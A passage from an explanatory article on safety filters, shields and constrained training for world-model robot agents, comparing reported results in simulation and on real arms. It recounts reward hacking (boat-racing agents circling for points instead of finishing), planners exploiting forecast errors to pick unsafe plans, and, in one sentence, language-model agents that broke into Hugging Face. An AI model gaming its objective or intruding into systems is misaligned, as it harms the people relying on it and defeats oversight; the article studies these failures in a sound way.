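Here J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost, b is the permitted cost and λ is the weight. Suppose b is 0 and each collision adds 1 to the cost. A careless policy earns 20 points with five collisions, and a careful one earns 15 with none. At λ = 0.5 the careless policy scores 17.5 and the careful one scores 15. Because the careless policy's collisions exceed the limit, training keeps raising λ, and once λ passes 1 the careful policy scores higher.

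The researchers tested the agent on simulated robots that had to reach targets or push objects without hitting anything. On five tasks with camera images, the version with a trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier Dreamer-based agent, and its penalty for safety violations was 94.3% lower. Each episode began in a safe place, so an agent could have avoided all penalties by standing still, but the difficulty was in finishing the task as well.

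The simulator reported every collision, so no one had to label data by hand. However, the weight rises only after the agent has broken the rule, which is much less acceptable in a kitchen than in a simulator. The limit also applies to an average, so it doesn't rule out any particular collision. Later work reduced the need for agents to learn from live mistakes. *VLM-SAFE* (2025), for example, uses existing recordings to train a DreamerV3 world model for driving, which predicts safety estimates as well as the road ahead.

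### A filter that overrides unsafe actions

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, left the robot's controller alone and added a filter that checks each action it proposes. The filter has to recognise trouble before it is visible. If a robot yanks an open bag of sweets up by its base, the sweets will fall out whatever it does next, even though the camera still shows them in the bag. The filter therefore learns a safety value

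V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)}

where ℓ(z) is positive in a safe state and negative after a failure, and z′ is the state that the world model predicts after action a. Let ℓ be 1 before a spill and −1 after it. Just after the yank, ℓ is still 1, but every action leads to a spill, so V is −1. A moment earlier the robot could still have lowered the bag, so V was 1. When an action would take V below a small margin, a fallback policy takes over.

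In a simulated test, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling either. A DreamerV3 agent controlled the arm, and the researchers had already trained it with a penalty for toppling. SQRL, an older kind of filter, estimates the risk of a violation.

| Method, 50 trials each | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 with a penalty | 64% | 36% | 0% |
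| DreamerV3 with SQRL, looser threshold | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| DreamerV3 with SQRL, stricter threshold | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| DreamerV3 with the new filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The new filter had the fewest violations, but the difference between 10 and 18 in 50 trials could still be chance. The results on a real robot arm were stronger. The researchers trained a controller to lift a bag of Skittles from the wrong end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet.

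To build this filter, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 attempts, including 150 demonstrations that ended in a spill, and labelled the failures by hand. They suggest that a vision-language model could do the labelling. The filter also worked with other colours of Skittles bag, but it failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. They suspect that the encoder encoded the M&M's bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but the predictor had never learned how the M&M's bags move.

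A filter like this can prevent only the accidents that its world model can predict, so the training data has to include some accidents. Spilling sweets to collect that data is easy, but causing accidents with knives would be unacceptable. Adding a new rule also requires relearning V, whereas LeCun's planner could apply the rule to its next action.

### Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous

If a world model's predictions are wrong, a safety filter trained on them learns the errors. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car whose training recordings never showed it entering one of two danger zones. The world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe spot elsewhere when it entered that zone. A filter trained on such predictions could learn to treat the danger zone as an escape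 route.

Their remedy is to train several predictors and measure how much they disagree. If u is the disagreement and ε is the highest level allowed, the filter replaces ℓ(z) with

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where κ is a positive constant. Whenever u exceeds ε, the second term is negative, and the filter treats the state as a failure however good the forecast looks. Nobody has to label the unknown danger. The researchers set ε from ordinary recordings that they had kept out of training, so that most familiar movements pass. They report that the filter prevented failures in simulation and on a real arm, including in the block-stacking game Jenga.

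Predictors can also agree on a wrong answer. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery patch where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as it had in training. The predictors hardly disagreed, and the car hit an obstacle when it used the filter that relied on their disagreement. Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each forecast with what the camera shows next. It uses recent errors to set the size of a region around the next forecast, then assumes the worst state in that region. On the slippery patch, the error jumped, the region grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

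This works when small errors come before large ones. If the first sign of a wrong forecast is the accident itself, the filter has no recent error to react to. Cao and Bansal partly allow for this by making the filter most cautious at the start, when it has little data.

### A shield around a JEPA planner

LeWorldModel, the small JEPA that LeCun co-authored, has no safety objective. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) keeps LeWorldModel's networks fixed and builds a safety check around them for parking a simulated car or tractor-trailer from overhead images. The vehicle must not hit anything or leave the area, and the trailer must not jackknife (fold against the tractor).

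One added network turns the JEPA's predicted representations into positions and angles, and another marks the unsafe areas in the current image, so the planner can check the safety rules using ordinary geometry. To allow for prediction errors, the researchers measured them on 1,000 recordings held out of training and widened each predicted path enough to contain about 95% of the real paths. The shield accepts an action only if the vehicle could still stop safely afterwards.

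They compared this with a planner on the same JEPA that added a large penalty to any plan with a predicted collision.

| Task, 96 trials each | Penalty: parked | Penalty: broke a rule | Shield: parked | Shield: broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 29.2% | 36.5% | 84.4% | 0% |
| Tractor and trailer | 35.4% | 41.7% | 82.3% | 0% |
| Car in a photorealistic car park | 57.3% | 12.5% | 99.0% | 0% |

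The shield improved safety without lowering the success rate, because a trial with a collision cannot count as a success. When the researchers switched it off but kept the decoded positions, the trailer planner parked in 60.4% of trials and broke a rule in 34.4%. When they kept the shield but removed the allowance for forecast errors, some violations returned.

With zero violations in 288 trials, the true rate could still be up to about 1%. At that rate, a vehicle that parked 20 times a day would break a rule about once every five days. The formal guarantee is narrower than the results. It covers one plan carried out without replanning, applies only to positions checked every fifth of a second, and assumes that obstacles stay still. It also doesn't account for errors in the map of unsafe areas. The two added networks needed labels for position and danger, which the simulator supplied for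 more than 12,000 episodes per task.

*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) takes a related approach with LeWorldModel. It measures errors in both the forecast and the learned constraint, then plans for the whole range of states those errors allow.

### Larger searches and longer forecasts

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that an inaccurate forecast can make an unsafe action look acceptable. In the car task, the penalised planner avoided plans with predicted collisions but still broke a rule in more than a third of trials. This result is consistent with model exploitation, in which the search favours plans because of errors in the model's forecasts, but the trials don't distinguish this from ordinary forecasting mistakes.

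JEPA-Shield is also exposed to this problem. Its planner examines 3,840 candidate plans for each decision about the trailer, but its safety margin is based on forecast errors from recorded driving. Suppose the forecasts for 50 of 1,000 candidates miss by more than the margin. A plan picked at random would have a 5% chance of being one of those 50. But if the errors also improve the plans' scores, 10 of the 50 might be among the 20 best-scoring candidates, and a plan picked at random from those 20 would have a 50% chance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds for the chosen plan only if its errors resemble the recorded ones. Their clean record suggests that the effect is small in parking, but they did not vary the number of candidates within a task, so the results don't show what a larger search would do.

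The basic LeWorldModel planner, which works towards a picture of the goal, succeeded much less often when the goal was farther away. Its success rate was 97% to 100% at about a metre, 30% to 33% at 2.4 metres, and 0% to 21% at 4 metres. The routes also differed, so distance may not explain the whole drop.

Huang and colleagues tested a planner that used the simulator itself as its world model, so its forecasts were exact. It still struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles. They attribute this to its short planning horizon and its lack of a critic to estimate costs beyond that horizon. A safe planner therefore seems to need either long forecasts, in which errors accumulate, or a learned critic, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

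### Obstacles missing from the plan

JEPA-Shield is evidence that engineers can read some of a JEPA's plans, since its added network recovered the vehicle's predicted position and angle well enough to check them. But no decoder can recover information the encoder has dropped. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested this in a maze where a planner steers a ball past a block. It used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so the same push was safe in one and caused a collision in the other. The block was plainly visible in the camera images.

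They then trained filters on three representations and set each one to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

| Representation the filter used | Scene pairs told apart | Dangerous pushes accepted where the block was the cause | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's own | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| The planner's, trained with safety labels as well | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
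| A separate safety encoder | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters met the 2% target, within the margin of error. The first met it by refusing many actions near walls, but it missed 15.3% of the dangers that the block caused. An inspector who looked only at the overall rate would have approved it. A picture decoded from the planner's forecast could not have shown where the block was.

The planner's encoder had even been trained with a loss for recovering the agent's actions, the kind that kept the robot arm in H-JEPA's representations. Such a loss trains the encoder to represent the ball, which the actions move, but probably not the block. Huang and colleagues found that SafeDreamer's safety depended heavily on its loss for reconstructing the image, which a JEPA doesn't have. The separate encoder fixed most of the problem, but it needed examples labelled as safe or dangerous, so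 someone has to know which kinds of danger to include.

### What carries over from language models

Some of these methods aren't specific to world-model agents. Huang and colleagues note that researchers also use the adjustable penalty to train language models. A safety filter resembles the classifiers that check a language model's output before it reaches a user. Nakamura and colleagues also showed that their filter works whoever is in control, by letting it override a person operating the arm remotely. A company could therefore put such a filter around a vision-language-action model and gain much of the safety benefit without adopting LeCun's design.

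The parking tests support this. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T, Nvidia's vision-language-action model, for the same tasks. In unfamiliar layouts, it parked the car in 15.6% of trials and broke a rule in 77.1%. With the trailer, it broke a rule in about 26% of trials, compared with 34.4% for the JEPA planner without its shield. However, GR00T hardly ever parked the trailer. For the trailer, at least, the JEPA planner's safety came from the shield and not from the world model alone. The researchers did not test GR00T with a shield.

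A world-model agent would lack the written reasoning that language-model agents usually produce. SIMA 2, for example, wrote down how it interpreted the ripe-tomato instruction, so a reader could check its interpretation. Written reasoning can leave out what produced an action, but it often gives an overseer a starting point for investigating it. A planner instead produces a record of actions, forecasts and costs, which is easier to compare with what happened next and shows exactly which cost term made a plan attractive. This record doesn't show how the agent understood a request, because the agent received the request as a cost function or a picture.

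### Marblestone's argument about human values

Adam Marblestone thinks the larger loss would be the human values that language models absorb from text, which he told Transformer are "fairly close to something you can tweak to be honest and helpful and harmless". Transformer illustrates the danger of learning from experience alone with an early OpenAI experiment in which agents raced boats and earned points for hitting targets along the course. The agents drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Similar behaviour would be alarming in a system that ran a hospital or a power grid. Marblestone says people may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising language models first.

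The boats did what their score rewarded, and a planner with a perfect world model could have found the same strategy. The argument is about what is left to guide a system when its objective is wrong. A language model has read many descriptions of races, so it will usually take "win" to mean finishing first.

A language model's predictions are also its actions, so learning to predict how people write shapes what it does. A JEPA trained on a million hours of video also learns from a great deal of human behaviour, but in LeCun's design the world model only forecasts, and the cost function determines what the agent does. A model trained on videos of thousands of parents handling babies gently may predict gentle parents very well, but the robot will still be rough if its cost function doesn't penalise roughness. Dreamer 4 is a partial exception, because its policy first imitates human players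 and is then penalised for straying from their style.

Marblestone's advantage is not permanent or complete. Developers increasingly train language models on automatically checked tasks, which reward results much as the boat race did. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were built from language models, and whatever values they had absorbed did not stop them. His argument is strongest against an agent that learns everything from reward, and weaker against a hybrid in which a language model interprets the request and a world model checks the plan.

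### From car parks to people

Observers can see a spilled sweet or a toppled block and will agree on how to label it, but this is often not true of distress or consent. The filters also learn from recorded failures, and nobody can ethically collect these when the failure is an injured person. Engineers could simulate such scenes, but the filter would then depend on how realistically the simulated people behave.

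Unlike parked cars, people also respond to the agent. A child may run towards a robot because it has stopped. These results are therefore good evidence for force limits, collision checks and emergency stops around machines, but weak evidence for the safety of an agent that operates in a family home. A useful next step would be to repeat the parking trials with pedestrians who react to the vehicle, and to raise the number of candidate plans until the shield fails.
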